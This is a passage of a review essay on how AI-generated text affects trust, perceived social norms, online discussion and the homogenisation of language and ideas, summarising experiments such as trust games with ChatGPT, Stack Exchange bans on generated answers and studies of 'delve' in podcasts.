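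The theory does not explain every result. If every Airbnb host used the same AI, good writing would no longer distinguish one host from another, so participants who thought AI had written the profiles should have rated the hosts more alike. Even so, the hosts with the strongest profile scored about 78 out of 100 whether participants thought people or AI had written the profiles, and the gap between strong and weak profiles remained large. Perhaps participants were responding to the facts in the profiles, which a host would still have had to supply. Or perhaps people rarely think about how much effort a text took until they have two kinds of text to compare.

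A letter that is hard to write may also exclude committed applicants. In the example, 20 of the 100 committed applicants write poor letters, perhaps because English is their second language or they have never seen a good application. AI would help them be judged on something other than their prose. But an employer who cannot rely on letters needs other evidence, and Röttger and colleagues note that employers may already be turning to it. An interview, for example, takes both sides more time than a letter.

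### Experts reading research summaries

One experiment seems to contradict the disclosure penalty. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with expertise in machine learning to judge abstracts of research papers. Each was the paper's original abstract, an LLM's edit of that original, or a new abstract that an LLM wrote from the full paper. Some participants knew which kind they were reading, and others had to guess.

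Participants who knew expressed more trust, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Abstract | Trust when guessing | Trust when informed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by people, edited by the LLM | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by the LLM | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Disclosure was therefore associated with higher trust in edited abstracts but made almost no difference to trust in fully generated ones. It was also associated with higher trust in abstracts written without AI, so the gain cannot be a reward for admitting AI use. The participants who had to guess suspected AI involvement in all three kinds of abstract, and their comments suggest that they spent some of their attention looking for traces of AI instead of judging the content.

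This evidence is weak, however, because each group had only about 35 people and the study tested whether trust was above zero in each group, not whether it differed between the groups. Researchers also read an abstract for its content and hardly expect it to be heartfelt, unlike a thank-you letter. The result is a good reason to think that the penalty depends on the readers and the purpose, but it is too weak to count against 13 experiments that found a penalty.

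### Games in which ChatGPT decides

AI can also act for someone instead of writing for them. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a preregistered experiment with 3,552 people, 2,905 of whom played five economic games in pairs for real money. In some cases ChatGPT decided for one of the two players, but that player still received the winnings or bore the loss, so anyone who treated ChatGPT badly was also treating a person badly.

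In this version of the trust game, players chose only whether to send their partner a fixed sum. When the partner was making the decision, 74% of players sent the money, compared with 62% when ChatGPT was deciding for the partner. Players also cooperated less with ChatGPT in the prisoner's dilemma (49% against 56%). In a game about dividing ten units of money, they offered ChatGPT an average of 4.5 units, compared with 4.8 for a human partner. Letting people adjust ChatGPT to their own personality beforehand did not reduce the difference.

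Some of this caution was justified. In the trust game, ChatGPT, acting on its player's behalf, returned little of the money it received. It always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, yet players still considered AI less cooperative than people. The researchers used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023, so current models may play differently. They also asked each player to decide for a human partner and for ChatGPT together, which may have enlarged the gap by inviting the kind of comparison that produced mistrust of Airbnb hosts in mixed settings.

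Other players knew only that their partner might have let ChatGPT decide. They behaved as they would towards a human, even though most expected partners to delegate often. Participants in the mixed Airbnb experiments were similarly unsure, but they became suspicious of particular hosts. They could look for clues in a text, while the players decided without seeing anything their partner had done.

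Players also delegated slightly more when they could hide it. They handed 41% of their decisions to ChatGPT when their partner would not find out, compared with 38% when the partner would know. They rated open delegation as slightly less appropriate than hidden delegation, perhaps because they expected partners to react badly.

People who use AI to write letters face a similar choice, with the added risk that someone will find out. Ober reports Schilke's warning that trust falls further when a third party exposes the use of AI than when the writer admits it. An article for the University of Arizona describes this as a dilemma, because writers risk a backlash if they disclose their use of AI and exposure if they don't. For example, if admitting it lowered trust by 18 points and exposure lowered it by 30, a writer who cared only about trust would do better to stay silent as long as the chance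 of exposure was below 60%. Writers have little reason to admit using AI to readers who recognise AI-altered posts less than half of the time.

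## Social norms: what seems common and what seems acceptable

People who hide their use of AI may do so because they expect others to disapprove. That expectation affects their behaviour even if it is wrong, and it can change when they see new evidence of what others do and think. Generated text can provide such evidence, or can seem to when it doesn't.

*Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) uses an online meeting to illustrate the difference between descriptive norms (beliefs about what most people do) and injunctive norms (beliefs about what most people approve of). If everyone has their camera on, the descriptive norm is to keep cameras on. The injunctive norm depends on what the others would think of someone who switched theirs off, which is harder to work out.

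The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has an influential account of how these beliefs lead to action. She defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they should. *Norms in the Wild*, a review of one of her books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls these two beliefs empirical and normative expectations, which correspond to descriptive and injunctive norms. *Social Norms*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that such expectations can sustain themselves because they lead to behaviour that confirms them.

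Suppose a village park has a rule that dogs must be on a lead. A dog owner's attitude is her opinion of the rule. If she clips on the lead every morning without thinking, and would do so even in an empty park, she has a habit. She is following a social norm only if she would stop on learning that hardly any other owners used a lead, or that nobody minded dogs being off one. Similarly, people who have picked up words that chatbots often use may say them out of habit, without believing that anyone expects it of them.

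A norm depends on beliefs about other people, so asking someone for her own opinion does not measure it. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged whether choices by a person or an LLM were socially appropriate. They could earn a 50p bonus for matching the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others believed.

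### How generated comments can create a false majority

The villagers discuss the lead rule on an online forum. Of 100 comments, 30 oppose the rule. Most of these are from owners who say they let their dogs run anyway. Someone then has an LLM write 50 more comments like these and posts them under invented names. Now 80 of the 150 comments (53%) oppose the rule, though 41 generated comments would have been enough for a majority.

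No villager has changed their mind about the rule, but a reader who treats the comments as a sample of local dog owners would now conclude that most of them ignore it. Her estimate of how many use a lead has fallen from 70% to 47%. If she uses one only as long as she thinks at least half of the other owners do, she stops. Her neighbours then see her dog running loose, which is real evidence that fewer owners are following the rule, and the false impression becomes slightly more accurate.

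AI-generated comments may be less likely to mislead people about things they can check for themselves, such as how many dogs are in the park. They probably have more influence on norms about things people rarely see each other do, such as declaring cash income or asking a chatbot for marriage advice.

A few comments can affect how readers behave. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026), about a million Facebook users saw posts by an American racial justice organisation with either no comments or two. Comments opposing the post raised the rate of reactions, comments and shares by 43%, though only from about 20 to 29 per 100,000 people. In a separate survey experiment with 3,868 people, opposing comments reduced donations to the organisation by 7.2%. Real Facebook users wrote all the comments, so the study is not direct evidence about generated text. It also could not establish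 whether readers took the comments as a sign of what others believed, were persuaded by the arguments, or were distracted from the post.

An opinion can influence readers even when they don't know where it comes from. *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information* (2025) tested the effect of promoting particular opinions to participants without identifying their source. When the promoted opinion was the second most popular, it changed places with the most popular one in 70% of cases.

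Generated text can also misrepresent a group's opinions even when every commenter is real. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-written paragraphs made their authors' opinions seem more extreme, so a forum with many AI-assisted posts could make a village look more divided than it is. If the edits favour one side, the group's average opinion can also appear to shift. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulated a debate about abortion on real social networks, with Google's Gemma 3 editing some users' posts. Average opinion stayed against abortion when nobody used the model and became more favourable as more users did. But the simulation relies on an assumed rule for how people respond to each other's posts, so it can't show that real people would respond that way.

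### AI agents in a group that has to agree

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, tested what happens when LLMs join a group as members. Each group had 24 players, a mix of people and AI agents running on Qwen2.5. Every player saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces, and described it in one English sentence. The players did this in random pairs for 40 rounds. After each round, each partner saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were, and the human players earned more for higher scores. The human players knew that a partner might be an AI but not how many agents there were.

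The table shows how similar the group's descriptions were in the last round. Higher numbers mean more agreement, up to a maximum of 1.

| Share of AI agents | People in the group | Similarity of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

Groups with few agents and groups with many both reached high agreement, but on different descriptions. The group with three agents settled on descriptions with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 settled on "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". The agents' descriptions resembled each other from the first round and changed less afterwards, so once there were enough agents, the people adapted more than the agents did. In the two groups with intermediate numbers of agents, neither side fully adapted to the other.

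Chen and colleagues ran only one group at each share of agents, so the pattern is uncertain. Players influence each other, so a group might agree more just because several people happened to think of a rabbit early on. Three extra groups, each with agents as a third of the players, provide a partial check. Two used the same model with added instructions, and neither agreed clearly more than the original group. The third used a smaller model, and agreement reached 0.73. The researchers infer that weaker agents, which are less consistent, disrupt a group less. This is plausible, but the gap could also be ordinary variation between groups.

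Afterwards, participants reread nine of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. They were about 0.46 points less willing if they thought the partner was an AI. Their willingness rose by about 0.23 points for each standard deviation closer the description was to the group's average. The researchers interpret this as pressure to conform competing with resistance to AI. But someone who found a description stilted could both suspect an AI wrote it and be less willing to adopt it, so part of the resistance may be dislike of the wording.

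In the group with 75% agents, people were more willing to adopt descriptions from partners they thought were AI than from partners they thought were human. But they agreed less with the group's final description than people in the group with 12.5% agents did. Both findings are tentative because the 75% group included only six people. They do fit the game's incentives, since people were rewarded for matching their partners whether or not they liked the description.

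The result was therefore closer to a convention, such as driving on the left, than to a social norm. People follow a convention because they benefit from doing what others do, and nobody had to disapprove of a player who kept writing "rabbit". The experiment suggests that agents can change what a group does without persuading its members, but it didn't test whether agents can change what a group considers right.

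Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying perceived norms in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*. They found that a mixed group of people and AI agreed more than people alone did. They passed statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease around a network of 25 positions for eight rounds. Each participant read the statements at neighbouring positions, chose the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it to fit the group's views. The researchers scored each statement 1 if it supported the link, −1 if it denied it and 0 if it was neutral, and measured polarisation by the variance of these scores.

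Polarisation ended at 0.45 in a network of people, at an average of 0.36 in networks of Grok AI agents, and at 0.20 in a network of half people and half Grok agents. Statements denying the link disappeared from the mixed network. This may differ from the tangram result because finding a position that a group can accept is a different task from matching its wording. But Gaubert and colleagues ran the human and mixed networks only once each, so chance could also explain the difference.

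### Does using chatbots make them more acceptable?

Norms about AI itself may also be changing. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. By the end, their average rating of how acceptable it is for people to turn to chatbots had risen by 0.17 points for advice, 0.45 for care, 0.47 for friendship and 0.74 for sharing intimate information.

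Using a chatbot may have caused these increases, but the study can't establish that because every participant used one. The researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot that knew nothing about them, one that remembered earlier conversations, or one that had a summary of their answers to a survey. Acceptance could have risen in all three groups because people had thought about the questions before, guessed what the researchers were interested in, or wanted to justify the hours they had spent. A group without a chatbot, like the one in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, would have helped rule out some of these causes.

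Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so the groups can be compared. People whose chatbot remembered them ended up 0.22 points less accepting of seeking advice from chatbots than people whose chatbot knew nothing about them. People whose chatbot had survey answers ended up 0.15 points less accepting than that same comparison group. These analyses were exploratory, but they don't support the idea that a more personal chatbot makes seeking such advice seem acceptable faster.

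Participants also gave their own views of what is acceptable. A participant could decide friendship with a chatbot is fine and still expect her colleagues to laugh at it. By Bicchieri's account, she might then not change her behaviour until she thought her colleagues had changed their minds too.

Beliefs about what colleagues do may affect how people feel about using AI. Kornowicz and colleagues asked British participants to imagine being new at a consulting firm, where either the manager or the other staff usually consulted an AI tool or a senior analyst. Participants then read that they had consulted one of the two for a report, and that the client was unhappy with the report. They reported more regret if they had gone against the usual practice, and more if they had consulted AI than if they had consulted the analyst. The extra regret about AI was smaller when the manager or staff usually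 used AI.

This suggests how a norm of using AI could spread. Each person who uses it openly makes it look more common, so the next person would feel less regret if it went wrong. But participants only imagined the regret, and the researchers had made the choice for them.

### Paying to punish LLM users

Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would give up money to punish someone for using an LLM. Workers counted emojis in five pictures, and some could press a button to see an LLM's correct answer. The researchers then told 491 British adults about workers who had got all five right and earned a £1 bonus. Each adult had 40p to keep or spend on reducing the workers' bonuses, and each 1p spent removed 5p. They made 13 such decisions, and the researchers carried out one of them.

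The table shows the average share of the bonus that participants destroyed.

| Tasks done with the LLM | Use that participants could see | Use that the worker reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Workers who had no access to the LLM also lost about 10% of their bonus, so some participants destroyed money even when the worker could not have used it. Workers who used the LLM on every task lost about 26 percentage points more. Their median loss was only 20%, so a minority of harsh punishers raised the average.

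The researchers conclude that people distrust claims of not having used an LLM, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that people punish heavy use. Workers who reported no use did lose more than workers whose lack of use was visible, but by less than 2p, and they did not lose detectably more than workers without access to an LLM.

Participants may have been enforcing a norm against using AI, or a broader one against earning the same money for less work. They might have punished a worker who copied the answers from a friend just as much, but the experiment didn't test this. Workers counting emojis have nothing left to contribute once they have the answer, unlike people who draft a report with an LLM and then correct it. Participants also saw every level of AI use, which encouraged them to compare the levels, although the results were similar when the analysis included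 only each person's first set of decisions.

People punished a worker more as the worker's LLM use rose, but the increase was smaller among people who regularly used LLMs themselves. The penalty might therefore shrink as more people become regular users, although regular users may have been more tolerant before they started.

Punishment could also hide how common AI use is. Suppose 12 of 20 people in an office use an LLM to draft reports, but nine of them hide it because they fear looking lazy. Their colleagues see only three users and conclude that the practice is rare and probably frowned upon, which gives the nine more reason to keep quiet. Psychologists call this shared mistake about what others do or think pluralistic ignorance. Schilke and Reimann found a penalty for disclosing AI use in all their experiments, and such a penalty makes pluralistic ignorance more likely.

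### Communities that banned generated answers

Some online communities have explicit rules against AI-generated text. Stack Exchange is a network of nearly 180 sites where volunteers answer questions on subjects from programming to the English language. Within about four months of ChatGPT's release, 18 of these sites had banned generated answers. Moderators looked for violations with detection software and their own judgement, and could suspend people who broke the rule.

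Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, compared 15 communities that banned generative AI with 85 similar ones that didn't, over the same weeks. After a ban, the number of questions rose by about 13% relative to the other communities. The share of questions that got a satisfactory answer within eight hours, as judged by the asker, fell by 3.3 percentage points, which is a large fall given that the average was about 16%. The number of answers per question did not detectably change.

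Both effects appeared only in communities outside science and technology, such as those on culture and the arts. In those communities, the number of questions rose by more than a fifth, and the share that got a quick, satisfactory answer fell by 6.7 percentage points. Ma and colleagues suggest that people who ask about these subjects care more about hearing from a person, and that people who answer had been able to produce a plausible reply quickly with an LLM.

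A ban removes generated answers and also shows members what the community expects, and either effect could have caused these changes. Detection software flagged only 3.6% of about 230,000 answers as AI-generated. That share fell sharply in communities with a ban and rose slightly in the others. Such software makes mistakes, but if generated answers were that rare, removing them alone seems unlikely to have attracted so many more questions. People also wrote longer and more sociable questions after a ban, which moderators could not have caused by deleting answers. This may be a sign that expectations changed, though nobody asked members what they thought others did or approved of.

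The communities chose whether to ban generated answers, and those whose members were already becoming more active might have adopted bans sooner. The first bans came so soon after ChatGPT's release that the researchers had little earlier data for comparison. ChatGPT's answers in early 2023 were also much less reliable than those of current models, so a ban today might exclude more good answers.

### Norms that people act on

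Few studies measure whether ordinary AI-generated text changes a norm that people then act on. More often, studies measure what people say they find acceptable, or how they react to someone who uses AI. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes a similar gap in research on people who let AI make decisions for them. Most of those studies examine intentions, willingness or reported use, and few observe whether people rely on AI when a decision matters.

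An experiment on the village forum could provide the missing evidence. Researchers would randomly assign dog owners to read the discussion with or without comments that neighbours had written with a chatbot. They would then pay the owners for accurate guesses about how many others use a lead and how many disapprove of those who don't. They would ask for each owner's own opinion of the rule separately, to distinguish changes in perceived norms from changes in personal opinion. They would not instruct the chatbot to take sides, because a deliberately slanted one would reveal little about everyday use. Over the following weeks, they would also count how many owners in the park used a lead.

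## Language and ideas becoming more alike

If many villagers on that forum used the same chatbot to write their comments, the comments could also start to resemble each other. Homogenisation is a fall in variety across a group, so nobody can detect it in a single text. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) notes that essays can become more alike in their claims, themes and examples as well as their phrasing.

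Each text can improve while texts as a group become less varied. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot to write speeches for colleagues' retirement parties, and it steers them all towards a joke, one good story and a toast. Rambling speeches get shorter and stiff ones get a joke, so every audience hears a better speech. But the speeches are now much the same, which only someone who went to several of the parties would notice.

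Suppose speeches sit on a scale from formal to chatty, and every writer moves their speech 30% of the way to a common centre. The gap between any two speeches then shrinks to 70% of its former size. Variance depends on the squares of those gaps, so it falls to 0.7², or 49%, of its former value. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI similarly narrowed the gap in how confident writers seemed to readers.

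Usually only some people use the tool. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, measure variety as the average difference between two texts picked at random. If a share s of writers use AI, then:

variety = (1 − s)² × H + s² × A + 2s(1 − s) × M

Suppose two unaided texts differ by 0.60 on average, two AI-assisted texts by 0.40, and one of each by 0.65, because AI-assisted texts are unlike what people write alone. Variety, the average difference between any two texts, is then 0.60 when nobody uses AI, 0.61 when a fifth of writers do, 0.58 when half do and 0.40 when everyone does. A study of a tool's first users could therefore miss the later fall.

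### Marker words in scientific papers

LLMs overuse certain words, so generated text can be detected across many papers even when nobody can identify it in a single one. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, searched 1.19 million papers from 2017 to 2025 for 379 such words, including "delves", "potential" and "these". The words fit any research topic, so a new disease or technique would not explain a sudden rise in their use. The researchers extended each word's 2018–2022 trend to predict how common it would have been without LLMs. Use above that prediction is called excess vocabulary.

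In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained "these", when the earlier trend pointed to 33%. LLMs must have helped with at least the extra 17%. The true share is higher, because some of the abstracts that LLMs helped to write would have contained "these" anyway. If q is the observed share and h the predicted one, the lowest possible share of LLM-assisted abstracts is:

(q − h) / (1 − h) = 0.17 / 0.67 = 25%

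This minimum would equal the true share only if every assisted abstract contained "these". Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers with at least one word from a longer list, chosen so that nearly every assisted paper should contain one. By this method, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of LLM help in December 2025. In simulated collections with a known true share, the method was off by less than two percentage points.

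A paper can count towards the 89% with only one polished paragraph, so the figure does not mean that LLMs wrote most of the text. In random passages of about 250 words, the share was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

Older methods give lower figures. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates that LLMs influenced 26.9% of abstracts in that field in 2025, up from 15.3% in 2024. It relies on simple differences in word frequency, like the 17 points for "these", which always underestimate LLM use. In a 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used LLMs for help with writing, which fits the higher estimates better.

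The weakest part of the method is the prediction. The estimate is too high if people now pick up LLMs' words and type them unaided, and too low if they avoid words that sound like AI.

The word counts also suggest that papers from different countries are becoming more alike. In 2022, 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 79% of papers from elsewhere contained at least one word from a list of 251. By 2025 the shares were 96% and 95%. Part of this convergence comes from the measure, because the English-speaking countries had almost no room to rise. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) also found signs of convergence, as clues to authors' native languages were weaker in abstracts from the LLM era. The clues faded further when the researchers had an LLM rewrite every abstract, though few authors would go that far.

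LLM editing can also push different texts in the same direction, as it did with the student essays on self-driving cars. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the students' own revisions changed the meaning only a little, and in various directions. The LLMs' revisions changed it more, even when the LLMs were told to make minimal edits, and the results were unlike any of the students' essays.

### ChatGPT's words in speech

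Unscripted speech is a better test than writing of whether people have absorbed an LLM's vocabulary, because someone can paste "delve" into a paper without ever saying it. In the largest study of such speech, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts, keeping only episodes that sounded like spontaneous conversation, and 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. The latest version covers podcasts up to April 2026. To find the words that ChatGPT favours, they had OpenAI's models polish older texts and compared the word counts before and after.

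Words become more or less common for many reasons, so simply comparing 2022 with 2024 would prove little. The researchers instead used a synthetic control, a method economists have used to study, for example, whether California's tobacco programme reduced smoking. No single state is a good match for California, so the economists compared it with a weighted average of other states whose smoking rates had together followed the same course before the programme began.

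Yakura and colleagues estimated how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT by combining the usage trends of other words. They chose words that had followed a similar course to "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's release and that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do. They left out the closest synonyms, whose use might have fallen as "delve" spread. If this combined trend, the control, predicts that 1.5% of episodes will contain "delve" and 2.16% do, its use is 44% above the control.

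That was the actual gap in science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after the release, with a margin of error from 22% to 63%. The table shows how the gap changed.

| Podcasts | "Delve" against its control, 13–18 months after release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all topics | +9% | −35% |

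In sports podcasts, use of "delve" was 7% below its control in the first of these periods. The early rise was clearest where speakers had probably read the most AI-generated text.

The researchers ran placebo tests to check whether their method finds effects where there should be none. They repeated the analysis on 100 of the comparison words, and none departed from its control as sharply as "delve" did. They also repeated it as if ChatGPT had come out on 28 earlier dates, and found no change in the words it favours. After the real release, 28 of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most became more common, 13 of them by clearly more than chance would explain, while two clearly became less common.

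Use of "delve" later fell below its control, perhaps because journalists and social media users had made the word famous as a sign of AI. OpenAI's models also stopped favouring it. Editing by GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds that an abstract contained "delve" by about 380, but editing by GPT-5 made the word rarer. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed more common.

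The study provides good evidence that ChatGPT changed how often people say certain words, but it does not establish that speakers became more alike. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer, and a person who starts saying "meticulous" but still says "careful" has slightly expanded their vocabulary. The podcast data also can't show whether speakers got a word from a chatbot, AI-assisted articles or each other.

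An experiment by the same team shows that people can pick up words directly from a chatbot. In this preregistered study, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's synonym 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

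People also copy each other's words in conversation, and Yakura and colleagues consider the two effects similar in size. The test came only minutes after the game, so the habit may not have lasted until the next day.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek are more cautious about the cause in *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025). They compared speech from two periods, mostly 2019 to 2021 and 2023 to 2025, using 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts. Use of twenty words associated with AI rose by about 23% on average, while use of their synonyms rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. Use of "delve" rose by 47%, close to the larger study's estimate, but the word was so rare that the rise could be due to chance. "Crucial" and "realm", which LLMs also overuse, became less common.

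Anderson and colleagues compared only two periods, so they could not tell whether the rise had begun before ChatGPT, and they do not rule out ordinary language change. The mix of speakers also changed. They took equal numbers of episodes from each show for both periods, but longer episodes raised the Lex Fridman podcast's share of the words from about 21% to 31%. The larger study addresses timing much better, so ChatGPT probably did contribute to the rise.

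### Stories, hypotheses and product ideas

In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which some people could get ideas from an LLM before writing a story. According to *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), the ideas made individual stories more novel and useful, especially for the least creative writers, but also made the stories more similar to each other. Barrett Anderson, Jash Shah and Max Kreminski found a similar pattern in brainstorming. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that each ChatGPT user in that study came up with more ideas, but that ChatGPT suggested similar ideas to different people.

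*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined results from 28 studies with a total of 8,214 participants. The variety of ideas fell by 0.86 standard deviations among people who worked with AI, which is a large effect by convention.

An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues from November 2026 illustrates such a fall in variety. They asked for explanations of why the stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. People working alone suggested that an artist was erasing an illusion, that a cloud was drifting past and that aliens were draining the stars' energy. Three of the AI's answers were a sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of organisms resembling dark matter and a living wave of dark matter. Human judges generally rated the answers higher as more of them came from AI, but the answers also became less varied. Variety fell fastest when people copied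 what the AI produced.

The similarity goes beyond style. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared students' ideas for products costing under $50 with ideas from GPT-4. GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top tenth by customers' stated intent to buy, but they were also much more alike. When the researchers had all the ideas reworded in a similar style, 80% to 90% of the difference in variety remained.

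A company looking for one good product might accept that tradeoff. The AI supplied more of the best ideas, and the company loses nothing by discarding 99 dull ones. But if its competitors all use the same model, they may all develop the same product.

### Indian writers and American suggestions

If the common style that writers converge on is closer to one culture's than another's, some writers have to change their style much more than others. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. The participants described a favourite food, public figure and festival, and asked their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

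With the AI suggestions, Indian participants wrote more like Americans. They chose more Western items, including food, and tended to describe Indian food and festivals as an outsider might, with fewer of the details someone who grew up with them would include. The suggestions saved Americans more effort than Indians, presumably because Indians had more to correct or ignore.

The study was small, with 24 Indians in the group without suggestions, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Participants were also writing in English for researchers. An Indian writing to her cousin about Diwali might be quicker to reject a suggestion that explains what Diwali is.

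### Older causes of sameness

Schools, editors and mass media made language more uniform long before LLMs. Anderson and colleagues point out that the printing press also helped to standardise written language. Standard language has benefits. For example, it can keep a Korean biologist's English from distracting reviewers, and readers of a methods section have little need for variety. Much of the convergence in scientific papers may therefore be harmless or even welcome.

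Comparing LLMs with older media also gives a reason for concern. Yakura and colleagues liken chatbots to early broadcasting because millions of people converse with a few systems. Newspapers and schoolbooks mostly gave people the same things to read, whereas a writing assistant also supplies words for a letter to a friend. None of these studies directly compares the influence of LLMs with that of older media, so there is no good estimate of how much uniformity LLMs add.

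Another objection is that people can use the same words and still think differently. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite research that found between 5 and 13 distinct meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that others meant the same thing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that LLMs made writing more uniform and less complex but left its core content unchanged.

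This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions about thought from podcasts. It is weaker against the experiments on ideas, where people produced similar content as well as similar sentences. But those experiments mostly measure what people submit while they have the tool, and someone who accepts a dark-matter story to finish a task may have thought of three others. However, Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues in which the similarity persisted after people lost access to AI.

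### Getting the variety back

Variety also depends on which models people use and how they use them. Terwiesch and colleagues scored sets of 100 product ideas from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more varied sets:

| Source of the ideas | Variety |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Mix of four companies' models | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o | 0.679 |
| Original GPT-4 | 0.585 |
| o3-mini | 0.495 |

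The mix was statistically indistinguishable from the students. Most newer models did better than the original GPT-4, but o3-mini, a later OpenAI model, repeatedly proposed desk organisers. All of these models are now old, so the comparison is more informative about the value of mixing than about current products.

Giving GPT-4o a different persona for each batch, such as a nursing student on night shifts, also increased variety. But personas do not reliably increase it. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study of business ideas and found that random personas made the ideas more alike in all four comparisons.

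Nguyen and colleagues found that variety was mostly better preserved when the AI drew on five models and many personas. Letting people write the final version also helped. When the AI only suggested ideas, people's hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and their stories were only slightly less varied.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments that let people use a chatbot more naturally. In these, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote pitches for a camera, half of them with GPT-5 Mini. The chatbot's first drafts were very alike, and many of its stories began with someone waking up. People rewrote so much that the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to each other than the finished texts. AI-assisted texts were still significantly more alike than unaided ones in 19 of 28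 comparisons.

Some participants could earn a bonus for originality and others for quality. Among people with AI, the originality bonus made the camera pitches more varied on six of seven measures, though they remained less varied than pitches written without AI. The stories showed a similar but statistically uncertain pattern. People offered the originality bonus still consulted the chatbot but kept less of its text. A student competing for a university place has a similar reason to rewrite a chatbot's text, while someone writing a retirement speech gains little from making it unlike other retirement speeches.

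Everyday use also lacks the coordination that made mixing work. Terwiesch and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ideas were far less varied when it produced each one in a separate session, because it had no access to its earlier suggestions. Most people use chatbots in separate sessions. Experience may not help either, since in Jo and Raghavan's experiments the people who had used AI most tended to keep more of its text.

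## Whether individual effects add up to a change in society

A fall in variety is by definition a change in a group, although the group in many of these experiments was a few hundred volunteers. The other effects are changes in individuals, such as the shifts in opinion of d = 0.2 to 0.25 after one-sided search summaries and slanted writing suggestions. The claim that everyday use of LLMs is changing society needs several further premises:

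1. Large numbers of people meet generated text on the same subject.
2. The systems push most of them in the same direction.
3. The effects last, or new exposure renews them before they fade.
4. Other influences, such as friends, newspapers and rival chatbots, do not cancel them.
5. People's answers in a survey match what they later do.

Each premise can be partly true, and each one that is only partly true shrinks the total.

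### A worked example

In the imagined congestion charge example, support averages 50 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 25. If everyone above 75 campaigns for the charge, 15.9% of people are campaigners, because that cutoff is one standard deviation above the average. If generated text raised everyone's support by 5 points (d = 0.2), the share would rise to 21.2%.

Suppose that the initial effect is 0.2 standard deviations, only half of the people read the text, 30% of the effect lasts, and opposing influences cancel half of what remains. The average shift is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015 standard deviations, or less than half a point out of 100.

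| Assumption added | Average shift (d) | Share who campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads the text | 0.2 | 21.2% |
| Only half read it | 0.1 | 18.5% |
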